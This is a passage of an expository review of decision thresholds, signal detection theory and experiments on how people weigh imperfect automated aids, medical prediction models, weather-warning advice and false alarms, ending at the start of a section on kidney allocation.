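A model can outperform treating everybody or nobody more easily than it can outperform an existing score, and many studies report only the easier comparison. *An artificial intelligence model to detect abnormal ejection fraction* tested software that looks for weak hearts on ordinary chest scans taken without contrast dye. Ejection fraction is the share of blood that the heart's main chamber pumps out with each beat. In four groups of patients, the software had a higher net benefit than following up everybody or nobody, mostly at low to moderate thresholds. Those thresholds are the useful ones for this tool because a positive result leads to an echocardiogram, a low-risk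 ultrasound scan of the heart that is worth doing even when the probability of a weak heart is fairly low.

A decision curve can mislead when a study hasn't defined what action a prediction should lead to. *Development and external validation of an interpretable machine learning model* describes a model that predicts which neurocritical care patients will die in hospital. The model's decision curve suggested a net benefit over both treating everybody and treating nobody. But at the cutoff used on outside data, nearly 70% of the patients flagged as high-risk survived to discharge. The article warns that the curve leaves out the particular harms of wrongly predicting death, and that doctors shouldn't use the cutoff to limit treatment.

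Those harms depend on what the doctor does next. A flagged patient has roughly a 30% chance of dying, which justifies an action if a miss would be more than about 2.3 times as bad as a false alarm. Closer monitoring easily meets that condition, so a doctor should follow a recommendation to monitor the patient more closely. Withdrawing life support does not meet it, because a false alarm could kill someone who would have lived, so a doctor should override a recommendation to withdraw it.

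## Laboratory tests of people working with an imperfect detector

In laboratory experiments, participants look at something ambiguous, such as a blurry picture or a square of coloured dots, and decide whether a signal is present, while an aid with a known error rate also gives an answer. The experimenter measures how well each participant does alone, calculates the best result that person and aid could reach together, and compares it with their actual result. By contrast, nobody can say exactly how far a surgeon should trust a tumour model, because nobody knows how good the surgeon's own evidence is.

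### Skill and cutoff

Signal detection theory represents each look at a case by a reading, a single number for how strongly the evidence points to a signal. Readings vary by chance, but they are higher on average when a signal is present. The usual version assumes that readings with and without a signal both follow normal (bell-shaped) distributions with the same spread. The distance between the two averages, in standard deviations, is d' ("d-prime"). A detector with a d' of 0 does no better than chance. When signals are present in half the cases, a detector with no bias toward either answer is right 69% of the time at a d' of 1, 84% at 2 and 93% at 3.

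The cutoff is the reading above which the detector answers "yes". Researchers measure it from the midpoint between the two averages, so a detector with a negative cutoff answers "yes" readily and one with a positive cutoff needs more evidence. Lowering the cutoff turns some misses into hits and some correct rejections into false alarms, but it doesn't change d'. Researchers calculate both quantities from the hit rate H and the false-alarm rate F:

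d' = z(H) − z(F)

cutoff = −½ × [z(H) + z(F)]

Here z converts a proportion into a number of standard deviations from the mean of a normal distribution, so z(84%) is about 1 and z(16%) is about −1. Someone who finds 82% of signals and raises false alarms in 14% of the other cases has a d' of 0.92 + 1.08, or 2.0, and a cutoff of 0.08, which is almost neutral.

The best cutoff follows from the expected-cost rule. A reading of x is e^(d'x) times as probable with a signal as without one. Multiplying this by the prior odds, setting the result equal to the threshold odds of 1/R, and solving for x gives

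best cutoff = [ln((1 − p)/p) − ln R] / d'

where p is the base rate, R is the cost ratio and ln is the natural logarithm. With equal costs and signals in half the cases, the best cutoff is 0. It rises when signals are rarer and falls when misses are more costly.

### One cutoff for each verdict

In 1985 Robinson and Sorkin published a model of a person working with an aid that returns only "yes" or "no". The aid gives its verdict first, and the person then examines the case. A "yes" has already raised the probability of a signal, so the person should accept weaker evidence and use a lower cutoff. After a "no" the person should use a higher one. If the aid's hit rate is Hₐ and its false-alarm rate is Fₐ, the best cutoffs are

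after "yes": [ln((1 − p)/p) − ln R + ln(Fₐ/Hₐ)] / d'

after "no": [ln((1 − p)/p) − ln R + ln((1 − Fₐ)/(1 − Hₐ))] / d'

where d' is the person's own. The gap between the two cutoffs doesn't depend on the costs or the base rate, but it does depend on the person's skill. Someone with a d' of 2 should move the cutoff only half as far as someone with a d' of 1, because each step along their scale carries twice as much evidence.

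Meyer and Kuchar give an example in which the person and the aid both have a d' of 1, signals are present in half the cases, and a false alarm costs half as much as a miss. The aid's cutoff is −0.3, so it flags 79% of signals and 42% of other cases. Without the aid, the person's best cutoff is ln(1/2), or −0.693. It falls by 0.628 to −1.321 after an alert, and rises by 1.006 to 0.313 if the aid gives no alert. The table shows the results of these cutoffs over 1,000 cases, in units of the cost of one false alarm.

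| Policy | Misses | False alarms | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person alone | 58 | 288 | 404 |
| Follow the aid | 106 | 210 | 422 |
| Person with two cutoffs | 59 | 227 | 345 |

The person does slightly better than the aid, and using both is clearly better than using either alone. The cutoffs also make a "no" from the aid easier to overturn than a "yes". At 0.313, the person should override a "no" when the evidence is at least 1.4 times as probable with a signal as without one, but should override a "yes" only when the evidence is at least 3.7 times as probable without a signal as with one.

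### How much the second detector can add

Meyer and Kuchar calculated the best possible combined d' for many pairs of person and aid, assuming that their errors are independent. This formula fits the results closely:

best combined d' ≈ √(d'ₚ² + d'ₐ² − 0.3 × d'ₚ × d'ₐ)

The subscripts stand for the person and the aid. The last term is the loss from receiving only a "yes" or "no" from the aid instead of its full reading. If the person and the aid each have a d' of 1, together they could reach 1.41 with full readings, but only 1.3 when the aid gives a "yes" or "no".

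That pair gains the most because their skills are equal. With signals in half the cases and equal costs, accuracy rises from 69% for either alone to 74% together. If the aid's d' is 2 instead, accuracy rises only from 84.1% for the aid alone to 84.8% together. The formula gives a combined d' slightly below the better detector's when the weaker one's d' is less than 0.3 times as large. An ideal user could always do at least as well as the better detector, so such a result should be read as no gain from the weaker one.

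The possible losses are larger than these gains, and can come from relying too much on a weak aid or too little on a strong one. Meyer and Kuchar conclude that designers should think carefully before pairing people and aids of very different skill. When the person and the aid have similar skill, misplaced trust does much less harm.

*Expertise, Automation and Trust in X-Ray Screening of Cabin Baggage* gives some support for this pattern. It compared certified airport screeners (average d' of 2.31) with novices (1.32). An aid improved the novices' detection but had no measurable effect on the certified screeners' detection. The evidence is weak, though, because the difference between the two effects was not quite statistically significant (p = 0.06).

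### A 93% reliable aid and seven ways to use it

People usually fall well short of the ideal. *Benchmarking Aided Decision Making in a Signal Detection Task* (Bartlett and McCarley, 2017) reports three experiments with 40, 37 and 36 adults. Participants played geologists sorting a mineral into two strains by deciding whether a square of dots was mostly blue or mostly orange. The task was hard because each dot had only a 52% chance of being the dominant colour. After practising, participants judged 100 squares alone and 100 with an aid whose d' was 3. The instructions said that the aid was right 93% of the time and that participants could disagree with it. They learned after each answer whether it was correct.

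Participants were right about 84% of the time alone and about 90% with the aid. The aid by itself would have been right 93% of the time, and an ideal user with the participants' skill would have been right about 95%. Having a person check the aid therefore gave worse results than always following it, even though the person had useful evidence of their own.

Bartlett and McCarley compared the d' participants achieved with the d' each of seven strategies would have produced. The table gives the differences across all three experiments.

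| Strategy | How the person uses the aid | Predicted minus actual d' |
|---|---|---|
| Optimal weighting | Averages both readings, weighted by skill | +1.00 |
| Uniform weighting | Averages both readings equally | +0.92 |
| Best two cutoffs | Uses the ideal cutoff after each verdict | +0.69 |
| No/no | Answers "no" only if both say "no" | +0.46 |
| Best decides | Always follows the more skilled of the two | +0.29 |
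| Probability matching | Sides with the aid in 93% of disagreements | +0.11 |
| Coin flip | Settles disagreements at random | −0.27 |

Participants did better than coin flipping but worse than five of the other strategies. Probability matching came closest to their performance, and Bartlett and McCarley suggest that designers could use it to estimate roughly how well people will do with an aid. But it doesn't describe how participants made their decisions, because someone who sided with the aid in 93% of disagreements would agree with it much more often than participants did.

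The two-cutoff model describes participants' behaviour better if the cutoffs move less than is optimal. The average cutoff was −0.54 after a "yes" and 0.60 after a "no", while the best cutoffs were −1.19 and 1.19. Participants moved their cutoffs in the right direction but only about half as far as they should have. According to the formula, their cutoffs would have been right for an aid that was correct 76% to 79% of the time.

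In two of the experiments, the aid also displayed a number showing how strong its evidence was, such as "Orange 2.14". With this aid, a rating of 2.14 meant odds of about 600 to 1 that the square was orange, while a rating of 0.2 meant odds of less than 2 to 1. Participants could have accepted the aid's answer when the rating was high and relied on their own judgement when it was low. Yet those who saw ratings did no better than those who saw only a colour. The instructions told them that a higher number meant the aid was more likely to be right, but not how much more likely. Showing people a score may therefore help only if they know what it means.

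### Small shifts and random deference

A different model fits the same data just as well. In this model, a person who disagrees with the aid defers to it with some fixed probability, however strong their own evidence is. Bartlett and McCarley prefer the model with small shifts, partly because the other model fits only if people's rates of deferring are spread evenly from never to always, which seems unlikely.

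The difference affects how useful overrides are. Someone whose cutoff moves too little still overrides the aid when their own evidence is strongest, so many of their overrides are right. Overrides by someone who gives way at random are just as common on weak evidence as on strong evidence. Training either person to trust the aid more would help.

People seem to mix the two strategies, shifting their threshold slightly on some trials and simply deferring to the aid on others. *Identifying inefficient strategies in automation-aided signal detection* (Tikhomirov, Bartlett and colleagues, 2023) reports two experiments in which participants used numerical readings to decide whether a signal was present. The readings separated signal from noise well for one group and less well for another. A model in which people switch between the two strategies at random from trial to trial fitted the data better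 than a model of either strategy alone.

Small shifts may not fully explain the 2017 results. A person with a d' of 2 who used the average cutoffs on every trial would have been right about 92% of the time, while participants were right 90% of the time. This evidence is only suggestive, because averaging over people with different skills and cutoffs could explain some of the gap.

### Better aids and harder tasks

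If people shift their cutoffs by about the same amount regardless of an aid's accuracy, they should waste more of a good aid than a poor one. For a person with a d' of 2, equal costs, and signals in half the cases, the best shift is 0.2 when the aid is right 60% of the time, 0.87 when it is right 85% of the time, and 1.59 when it is right 96% of the time. A modest shift that is about right for the poorest aid would therefore be much too small for the best.

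Bartlett and McCarley (2020), in *Ironic efficiency in automation-aided signal detection*, tested aids that were 60%, 85% and 96% reliable. The two more reliable aids improved people's performance, and the 60% aid did not. But people came close to the best possible result with the 60% aid, where there was little to gain, and fell far short of it with the other two.

Munoz Gomez Andrade, Bartlett and colleagues (2025), in *Leaving money on the table*, varied the reliability of the aid and the difficulty of the task among 127 participants. People fell short of the ideal in every condition, and furthest short with the most reliable aid and the hardest task. The effect of difficulty also follows from the formula for the best cutoff, which divides the shift by the person's d'. With a 93% reliable aid, a person with a d' of 2 should shift the cutoff by 1.3, and a person with a d' of 1 by 2.6. People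 who struggle with a task should depend on the aid more, but they don't increase their dependence enough.

The same pattern appears when researchers vary the skill of both person and aid. Douer and Meyer (2019), in *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making*, asked 60 students to play quality inspectors. On each trial, students saw a rectangle and decided whether it was an intact item or a defective one, which tended to be longer. A red or green light gave the aid's verdict. The experimenters set the students' d' at 1 or 2.3 by changing how much the lengths of intact and defective items overlapped. Every student used one aid with a d' of 1 and another with a d' of 2.3.

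| Person's d' | Aid's d' | Best gap between cutoffs | Actual gap | Best combined d' | Actual combined d' |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.6 | 1.2 | 1.3 | 1.1 |
| 1 | 2.3 | 3.9 | 2.0 | 2.3 | 2.0 |
| 2.3 | 1 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 2.3 | 2.1 |
| 2.3 | 2.3 | 1.7 | 1.1 | 3.0 | 2.6 |

The less skilled students with the better aid should have moved their cutoffs the most, but they fell furthest short of the ideal shift. Their combined d' was 2.0, below the 2.3 they would have reached by copying the light. They had probably noticed that the aid was good, since students in both groups rated the better aid 5.4 out of 7 and the weaker one 3.9. Douer and Meyer think the less skilled students overestimated their own ability relative to the aid's.

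Most of these tasks are abstract, and performance may be worse in realistic ones. In *Measuring the Efficiency of Automation-Aided Performance in a Simulated Baggage Screening Task* (2021), participants searched realistic images with an aid and fell much further short of the ideal than people had in abstract experiments.

### Obeying an alarm and relying on silence

The aids described so far made misses and false alarms at equal rates. Most warning systems don't, because designers usually try hard to avoid misses. Researchers therefore distinguish two kinds of trust. Compliance means accepting the aid's positives by acting when it gives an alarm, and reliance means accepting its negatives by holding back when it is silent.

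How readily people act on an aid's alarms (compliance) should depend on how often the alarms are right, and how readily they trust its silence (reliance) should depend on how often the silence is right. If designers lower the aid's cutoff without improving its d', it will catch more signals but raise more false alarms. People should then comply less with its alarms and rely more on its silence.

Douer and Meyer tested this in a second experiment. Thirty students with a d' of 1 inspected items, 40% of which were defective, using two aids that each had a d' of 2.3. The students earned 1 point for a right answer, lost 1 for rejecting an intact item and lost 2 for accepting a defective one. Compared with a right answer, a miss was 3 points worse and a false alarm was 2 points worse, so the cost ratio was 1.5.

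One aid used a cutoff suited to that ratio. The other used a cutoff suited to a ratio of 50, and it flagged 99.6% of defective items but also 65% of intact ones. Its red lights were correct only about half the time, but its green lights were correct 99% of the time.

| Aid | Light | Best cutoff | Average cutoff used |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced | Red | −1.95 | −1.0 |
| Balanced | Green | 1.95 | 1.0 |
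| Alarm-prone | Red | −0.4 | −0.1 |
| Alarm-prone | Green | 4.6 | 0.6 |

With the alarm-prone aid, the students treated red lights almost ideally, giving them little weight and judging mostly by the rectangle. They were further from ideal with green lights. The best cutoff there was 4.6, so high that a student with a d' of 1 should practically never override a green light. With a cutoff of 0.6, a student would reject about one in seven of the intact items that the aid had cleared. The student would reject about 40 intact items for every defective one caught, although a miss was only 1.5 times as costly as a false alarm.

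The students also relied less on the alarm-prone aid's green light than on the balanced aid's, although it was correct more often (99% against 91%). The false alarms seem to have lowered their trust in the aid as a whole. A fail-safe design can then lose part of its advantage, because people keep checking cases the aid has correctly cleared.

This agrees with several earlier experiments described by Wiczorek and Meyer (2016) in *Asymmetric effects of false positive and false negative indications*, which found that an aid's misses reduce only people's reliance, while its false alarms reduce both compliance and reliance. One explanation is that people notice false alarms more easily. Another is that people are especially afraid of missing something, so any doubt about the aid makes them stop relying on it when it gives no alarm.

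### Perceived risk and the urge to check

Wiczorek and Meyer tested whether perceived risk changes this pattern. They showed 72 students blurry pictures of nine digits for one second each and asked them whether the digit 3 was present. After an aid showed its result, students could answer at once or give up 2 points to see the picture for another three seconds. They gained 10 points for a right answer and lost 10 for a wrong one.

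Half the students read that they were screening for cancer with an alarm system that showed red and green signals. The others read that they were sorting two types of tissue with a decision aid that showed two shades of blue. The points were the same in both versions. Each student had one of three aids:

| Aid | Share of "yes" verdicts that were right | Share of "no" verdicts that were right |
|---|---|---|
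| Neutral | 80% | 80% |
| Alarm-prone | 60% | 80% |
| Miss-prone | 80% | 60% |

A right answer was worth 20 points more than a wrong one, so giving up 2 points for a second look was worthwhile only if it raised the chance of being right by more than 10 percentage points. This was true whether or not the picture represented cancer, but students checked more often when they thought they were screening for cancer. The increase was greater after a "no" than after a "yes".

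The story mattered for students with the alarm-prone aid but hardly affected those with the other two. In the cancer version, students with the alarm-prone aid checked more than any other group, and they checked "yes" and "no" verdicts about equally, although "no" verdicts were right more often. In the tissue version, they checked less than any other group.

The students probably judged the relative harm of misses and false alarms from the story. Missing a cancer is much worse than a false alarm, so someone who took the story seriously would want more certainty before accepting a "no". That was a mistake under the experiment's points system, but it would be right in a real clinic. The experiment was small, with about 12 students for each combination of aid and story. In the tissue version, students with the neutral aid also checked its "no" more than its "yes", perhaps because looking for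 a 3 still felt like looking for a target. Wiczorek and Meyer say their results favour the fear of missing something as the explanation for fragile reliance, but don't settle the question.

### Is a small shift a mistake?

Someone who doesn't know how good an aid is should shift less than someone who knows it is excellent. The best shift depends on the average chance that the aid is right, and a small possibility that it is poor lowers that average. Suppose a person with a d' of 2 thinks an aid is equally likely to be right 60% or 96% of the time. Suppose also that costs are equal and half the cases contain signals. The average is 78%, so the best shift is 0.63, compared with 1.59 for an aid known to be right 96% of the time. The table shows how often the person would be right.

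| Shift | If the aid is 60% reliable | If the aid is 96% reliable | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 (ideal for the 60% aid) | 84.6% | 88.1% | 86.4% |
| 0.63 | 82.7% | 93.7% | 88.2% |
| 1.59 (ideal for the 96% aid) | 70.8% | 96.7% | 83.7% |

Trusting the aid fully would be unwise, because a person would lose much more if the aid is poor than they would gain if it is excellent. Participants in the 2017 experiments behaved as someone might who saw a two-thirds chance that the aid was 93% reliable, as stated, and a one-third chance that it was guessing and so 50% reliable, which averages to about 79%.

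But those participants had good reason to drop their doubts. They practised with the aid on 50 squares and learned the right answer after each one. An aid that was only guessing would almost never get 46 of them right, so by the start of the test, anyone tracking its record should have known it was very reliable. The participants lost accuracy by shifting so little, and ignorance about the aid can't explain much of that loss.

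People also adjust too little when they have no aid, which doubt about the aid can't explain. Meyer and Kuchar cite experiments on hearing and vision, factory inspection and reading dental X-rays in which people moved their cutoffs too little when base rates or payoffs changed. Researchers call this "sluggish beta", after the Greek letter they use for the likelihood ratio at the cutoff. In some of the aided experiments that Meyer and Kuchar review, participants made the opposite mistake and kept responding to a warning that was unrelated to the truth. People would give too much weight to worthless aids and too little to good ones if they started by assuming that every aid is moderately good and learned slowly from experience.

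Whether the habit is a mistake outside the laboratory therefore depends on what users can find out about the aid's accuracy. A new user of a commercial aid may have only the seller's word for it, so a cautious shift is sensible. A user with years of feedback on the same aid should shift much further.

### The cost ratio that hardly varied

These experiments varied the aid's reliability, its cutoff, the difficulty of the task and the story participants read, but not the participants' cost ratio. Bartlett and McCarley's 2017 experiments either gave no points or penalized misses and false alarms equally. The formulas in *Calculating Optimal d' for Aided Conditions*, the supplement to *Leaving money on the table*, assume symmetric payoffs. Wiczorek and Meyer changed how serious a miss sounded but kept the points the same. Douer and Meyer fixed the ratio at 1.5 and chose a base rate that cancelled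 it, so the best cutoff without an aid was exactly neutral.

When costs are unequal, shifting the cutoff too little may cause a much larger error after one verdict than after the other. Suppose a miss is nine times as costly as a false alarm, signals are present in half the cases, the aid correctly classifies 93% of signals and 93% of other cases, and the person's d' is 2. After a "no", the costs lower the best cutoff and the verdict raises it, leaving it at 0.20. After a "yes", both lower it, to −2.39. If the person responds to both the costs and the verdict only half as strongly as they should, their cutoffs will be 0.10 and −1.20, which is nearly right after a "no" but far off after a "yes".

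Over 1,000 cases, this person would wrongly dismiss six or seven real signals that the aid had flagged, while an ideal user would dismiss almost none. They would also avoid about 12 more false alarms than the ideal user, but since each miss costs as much as nine false alarms, the extra misses would outweigh that benefit. If false alarms were nine times as costly as misses, the pattern would reverse, and the person would override too many negatives. This is a prediction from the model, and an experiment would have to vary the costs to test it. Some weather experiments, in which participants pay real money for protection, do this.

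## Weather warnings with a cost ratio built into the advice

A forecast of ice, flooding or a hurricane leaves people to choose between paying for protection and risking a larger loss. Meteorologists analyse this choice with the cost-loss model, which LeClerc (2014), in *Communicating Weather and Climate Uncertainty*, his doctoral dissertation in psychology, credits to a 1952 article by Thompson. Suppose that protection costs the same whether or not the bad weather comes, and prevents the whole loss if it does. Protecting is cheaper on average when

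probability × loss > cost, which is the same as probability > cost / loss

The threshold probability from earlier sections can be written as the cost of acting divided by the loss avoided. If salting a town's roads costs $1,000 and a freeze on unsalted roads costs $6,000, the threshold is 1/6, or 16.7%. The ratio of miss cost to false-alarm cost is 5 rather than 6, because a miss costs only $5,000 more than salting would have. If salt prevented only three quarters of the damage, the loss avoided would be $4,500 and the threshold would rise to 22%.

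### Two users of the same advice

Suppose the town recommends salting whenever the chance of a freeze is above 16.7%. From "salt", other users can infer only that the chance is above the town's threshold, and from "don't salt" only that it is below. Over 100 winter nights with calibrated forecasts, the advice might look like this:

| Chance of a freeze | Nights | Freezes | Town's advice |
|---|---|---|---|
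| 2% | 50 | 1 | Don't salt |
| 10% | 20 | 2 | Don't salt |
| 30% | 20 | 6 | Salt |
| 60% | 10 | 6 | Salt |

A hospital pays $200 to salt its ambulance bay and loses $5,000 if the bay freezes unsalted, so its threshold is 4%. It should accept every "salt" recommendation, since a chance of freezing above 16.7% is also above 4%, but it should override "don't salt" on the nights with a 10% chance of freezing. A warehouse pays $500 to salt its yard and loses $1,000 if the yard freezes unsalted, so its threshold is 50%. It should accept every "don't salt" recommendation and override "salt" on the nights with a 30% chance of freezing.

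In general, a user who knows nothing beyond the forecast should override only negatives if their cost ratio is higher than the adviser's, and only positives if it is lower. A manager whose yard lies in a frost hollow has additional evidence, which may justify overriding the advice in the other direction too.

The bare advice doesn't show which nights to override. After "don't salt", the chance of a freeze is 3 in 70, or 4.3%, which is just above the hospital's threshold, so the hospital should salt every night. After "salt", the chance is 12 in 30, or 40%, which is below the warehouse's threshold, so the warehouse should never salt. Both should ignore the advice entirely, although both could use the probability behind it:

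| Policy over 100 nights | Hospital's total cost | Warehouse's total cost |
|---|---|---|
| Follow the town's advice | $21,000 | $18,000 |
| Ignore the advice | $20,000 | $15,000 |
| Apply own threshold to the probability | $15,000 | $14,000 |

### Salting roads for money

Psychologists have used a game to test what people do with such advice. The game comes from *A laboratory study of the benefits of including uncertainty information in weather forecasts* (Roulston, Bolton and colleagues, 2006). Susan Joslyn of the University of Washington and her student Jared LeClerc adapted it and published results in *Uncertainty Forecasts Improve Weather-Related Decisions and Attenuate the Effects of Forecast Error* (Joslyn and LeClerc, 2012) and *The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather-Related Decision Making* (LeClerc and Joslyn, 2015). The dissertation describes the experiments in full.

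Each participant manages a company that keeps a town's roads free of ice. Every night they see a temperature forecast and either pay $1,000 to salt the roads or leave them unsalted and pay a $6,000 penalty if the temperature drops to freezing. Then they learn the actual temperature. The dollars are virtual, but participants who finish with enough of them receive a few real dollars. Unlike an official who has to answer for disobeying advice, participants face no penalty for the disobedience itself.

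The first experiment had 304 participants and 120 nights. Some participants saw only the expected temperature. Others also saw the probability of a freeze, the same probability as a frequency ("20 out of 100 days like this"), or a recommendation from a "Decision Support Aid". The aid recommended salting whenever the probability was at least 17%, so anyone who followed it would have made the best decision every night.

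Very few did. The table covers the 150 participants in the analysis who saw the more accurate forecasts first. The middle column shows how much more their decisions cost per night, on average, than the best possible decisions. The last two columns show how often they chose wrongly on nights just below and just above the threshold.

| Information added to the temperature | Extra cost per night | Salted at 10–16% | Didn't salt at 17–23% |
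|---|---|---|---|
| None | $330 | 30% | 51% |
| Recommendation | $293 | 22% | 51% |
| Probability | $223 | 10% | 65% |
| Frequency | $205 | 21% | 54% |

The recommendation did not significantly change the cost, while the probability and the frequency both helped. But people who saw the probability withheld salt too often when the chance was between 17% and 23%. They could tell cold nights from mild ones but compared the probability with the wrong threshold. Only two of the 155 people who saw a probability or frequency described anything like dividing the cost by the penalty. The few in the probability group who named a cutoff averaged about 31%, which would be right if a miss cost a little over twice as much as a false alarm, but it cost five times as much.

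The benefit of probabilities did not extend to participants who began with a run of less accurate forecasts. They did equally badly whatever information they had, even after the forecasts improved.

A second experiment, with 169 participants, tested whether people had ignored the aid because they didn't know where its recommendations came from. Some read the full calculation, including the 17% threshold, and others read why following the advice pays off in the long run. Neither explanation raised trust or lowered the average cost. The groups with advice averaged between $1,074 and $1,082 a night, compared with $1,094 for participants without it. Always following the advice would have averaged $924. Even salting every night would have cost $1,000, less than any group's average.

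In a third experiment, with 178 participants, people given both a recommendation and a probability had an average cost of $1,034, compared with $1,121 for people who saw only the temperature. LeClerc concludes that the combination keeps the strengths of both, including that the recommendation prompts salting at low probabilities. The results don't support the claim about prompting, because when the chance was between 17% and 23%, people with both kinds of information failed to salt 60% of the time, against 55% for people with neither.

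### Advice built on the wrong costs

A larger experiment, which LeClerc and Joslyn designed to study false alarms, also tested advice based on a cost ratio different from the user's. The penalty was now $5,000, so the threshold was 20%, and 388 people played for 60 nights. The aid recommended salting at a chance of 10%, 20%, 30% or 40%, depending on the group, and half of the groups with advice also saw the probability. Only the 20% aid matched the participants' costs. The 40% aid suited a user for whom a miss is 1.5 times as costly as a false alarm, but for these participants a miss was four times as costly.

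| Aid recommends salting at | Nights it did so | False alarms among them | Freezes missed by obeying | Cost per night of obeying | Actual cost, advice only | Actual cost, advice and probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 56 | 68% | 0 | $963 | $1,084 | $1,028 |
| 20% | 45 | 64% | 2 | $920 | $1,050 | $991 |
| 30% | 30 | 60% | 6 | $963 | $1,033 | $994 |
| 40% | 15 | 53% | 11 | $1,138 | $1,042 | $997 |

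People with the 40% aid were right to disobey its advice not to salt, because the roads froze on 11 of those 45 nights (24%), which is above the participants' threshold. Without a probability, they should have overridden every "don't salt" and accepted every "salt", which would have cost $1,000 a night. They averaged $1,042, less than obeying would have cost. Those who also saw the probability averaged $997.

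People with the 10% aid had the opposite problem. On 11 of the 56 nights when it recommended salt, the chance of freezing was between 10% and 20%, and they should not have salted. Without the probability, they couldn't tell which nights those were. But the roads froze on 32% of those 56 nights, so following every recommendation was still better than ignoring the aid.

### Crying wolf

The cry-wolf effect is people's tendency to obey warnings less after false alarms. Residents of Carnation, Washington, have had repeated false alarms from the town's emergency warning system. According to Nautilus' *Crying Wolf in an Age of Alarms*, the mayor drove to the evacuation site each time the alarm sounded, and nobody joined him. Staff on the Deepwater Horizon oil rig had switched off the general safety alarm so that false alarms wouldn't wake people at night, and in 2010 a gas blowout there killed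 11 workers. Ugarov, Gaduh and McGee (2026), in *Preferences for Warning Signal Quality*, suggest that the disabled alarm may have raised the death toll.

The evidence for the effect is mixed. Field research that LeClerc reviews found that most people who evacuate unnecessarily for a hurricane would evacuate again. In the salting game, the group with the most false alarms made the worst decisions and trusted the aid least. But raising the aid's threshold from 20% to 30%, as some forecasters have proposed, did not significantly change trust, obedience or cost. This may be because the share of salting recommendations that were false fell only from 64% to 60%. The higher threshold also raised the number of freezes missed by obeying from two to six. Adding the probability to the advice helped more, cutting the cost by $59 a night and increasing obedience.

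Whether a person should ignore an aid that often gives false alarms depends on their costs. With nothing else to go on, they should act on an alarm as long as the share of alarms that prove right is above cost/loss. If salt costs $1,000 and the penalty is $5,000, they can tolerate up to 80% false alarms, so none of the four aids in the table gave false alarms often enough to ignore. A warehouse with a threshold of 50% should ignore all four.

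A good warning system can therefore give frequent false alarms. If the loss is 25 times the cost of protection, an alarm is worth giving even when it has a 24 in 25 chance of being false. People who ignore such alarms because they are usually false are using a threshold of 50%, as if a miss were no worse than a false alarm.

False alarms can still be evidence about a system whose accuracy is unknown, but it takes many of them. In the first version of the game, about 60% of the recommendations to salt were false alarms, and participants gave up on the advice after an average of three nights. At that rate, three false alarms in a row would happen about one time in five. Ten in a row would happen less than one time in a hundred, so they would be a much better reason to doubt the aid.

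### When people disobey good advice

False alarms do more damage when people are advised to do something they wouldn't have done anyway. In *Cry Wolf or Equivocate?*, Bolton and Katok (2018) had 240 students play 100 rounds of a cost-loss game, in which they could pay each round to avoid a possible loss of 100 tokens. Protection cost 25 tokens for half the students and 75 for the other half, so it was worth buying when the chance of a loss was above 25% or 75%, respectively. That chance varied from round to round and averaged 50%. Without a forecast, the best default was to protect at the low price and take the risk at the high one.

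Some students saw each round's probability, some saw a recommendation based on it, some saw both and some saw neither. The table shows how often they took the best action.

| Information | Price | Best to keep to the default | Best to depart from it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 75 | 77% | 22% |
| Neither | 25 | 70% | 28% |
| Recommendation | 75 | 86% | 62% |
| Recommendation | 25 | 87% | 68% |
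| Probability | 75 | 81% | 88% |
| Probability | 25 | 78% | 94% |
| Both | 75 | 83% | 82% |
| Both | 25 | 83% | 91% |

A recommendation worked slightly better than a probability when it confirmed the default, and much worse when it contradicted it. Students given a recommendation ignored too many warnings at the high price and too many all-clears at the low price. They had the same costs as the adviser, so they had no reason to override either.

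The cry-wolf effect explains part of this. Each earlier wrong forecast lowered the odds that students would depart from the default when they should. Bolton and Katok estimate the drop at roughly 5% for students who saw a probability and 9% for those who saw only a recommendation. People who lose faith in a forecast fall back on the default, so lost trust does no harm when the default is right. People may keep more trust in a probability after errors because a 70% forecast, unlike the advice to "take the cost", allows for being wrong three times in ten.

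If the probabilities were spread evenly between 0 and 100%, wrongly overriding a recommendation cost the students an average of 12.5 tokens, or just over one cent. People might be more careful with a house or a child at stake, though the hurricane evidence suggests that many aren't. About 40% of residents ignored mandatory evacuation orders for Hurricane Ike in 2008.

A follow-up with 118 students at a different university found the same main result. As in the salting game, explaining how the recommendation worked did not significantly increase correct decisions.

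### Paying for fewer misses or fewer false alarms

If people understood what errors cost them, a designer could ask which kind of warning they prefer and set the aid's cutoff accordingly. Ugarov and colleagues tested whether people have this understanding. They gave 207 people $25 and told them the chance of drawing a black ball, which would cost them $20 unless they paid $5 for protection. Protection was therefore worth buying, on average, when that chance was above 25%. Participants then said how much they would pay for a hint about the ball's colour before deciding. The hint came from a cartoon gremlin picked at random from a group. Some gremlins always told the truth, some always said "black" and some always said "white", so the mix fixed the rates of false alarms and misses.

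An extra false alarm wastes $5, and it can happen only if the ball is white. An extra miss costs $15 more than protecting would have, and it can happen only if the ball is black. The value of a useful hint therefore falls with each kind of error by

false-alarm rate × (1 − base rate) × $5

miss rate × base rate × $15

When the ball is black in 10% of cases, raising the false-alarm rate by ten percentage points lowers the hint's value by 45 cents, and raising the miss rate by the same amount lowers it by 15 cents. When the ball is black in half the cases, the reductions are 25 and 75 cents. The two reductions are equal only when the ball is black in 25% of cases.

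Participants reduced their offers by almost the same amount for both kinds of error at every base rate. As a result, they offered too much for hints with many false alarms when black balls were rare, and for hints with many misses when black balls were common. Differences in risk tolerance didn't explain this. The most likely reason is that many people just counted dishonest gremlins. About a third (70 of 206) mentioned the number or presence of dishonest gremlins when explaining their choices.

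The same confusion led some people to override reliable negatives. If a group contains only honest gremlins and ones that always say "black", a "white" must be true. Yet 28% of participants paid for protection after such a "white", compared with 5% when every gremlin was honest. Earlier laboratory experiments found that false alarms also make people trust an aid less when it gives no warning. Participants here had not experienced any false alarms, but knowing that the hint could produce them was enough to lower their trust.

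### Offering kidneys in or out of order

A 2026 study of kidney transplants applies the same threshold to a loss that is harder to value in money. In the United States, an organisation that recovers a kidney from a dead donor offers it to patients in a fixed order of priority. The kidney deteriorates while patients and their doctors refuse it, and in 2023 nearly 30% of recovered kidneys were never transplanted. The organisation can instead place a kidney out of sequence, which is faster but bypasses people higher on the list.

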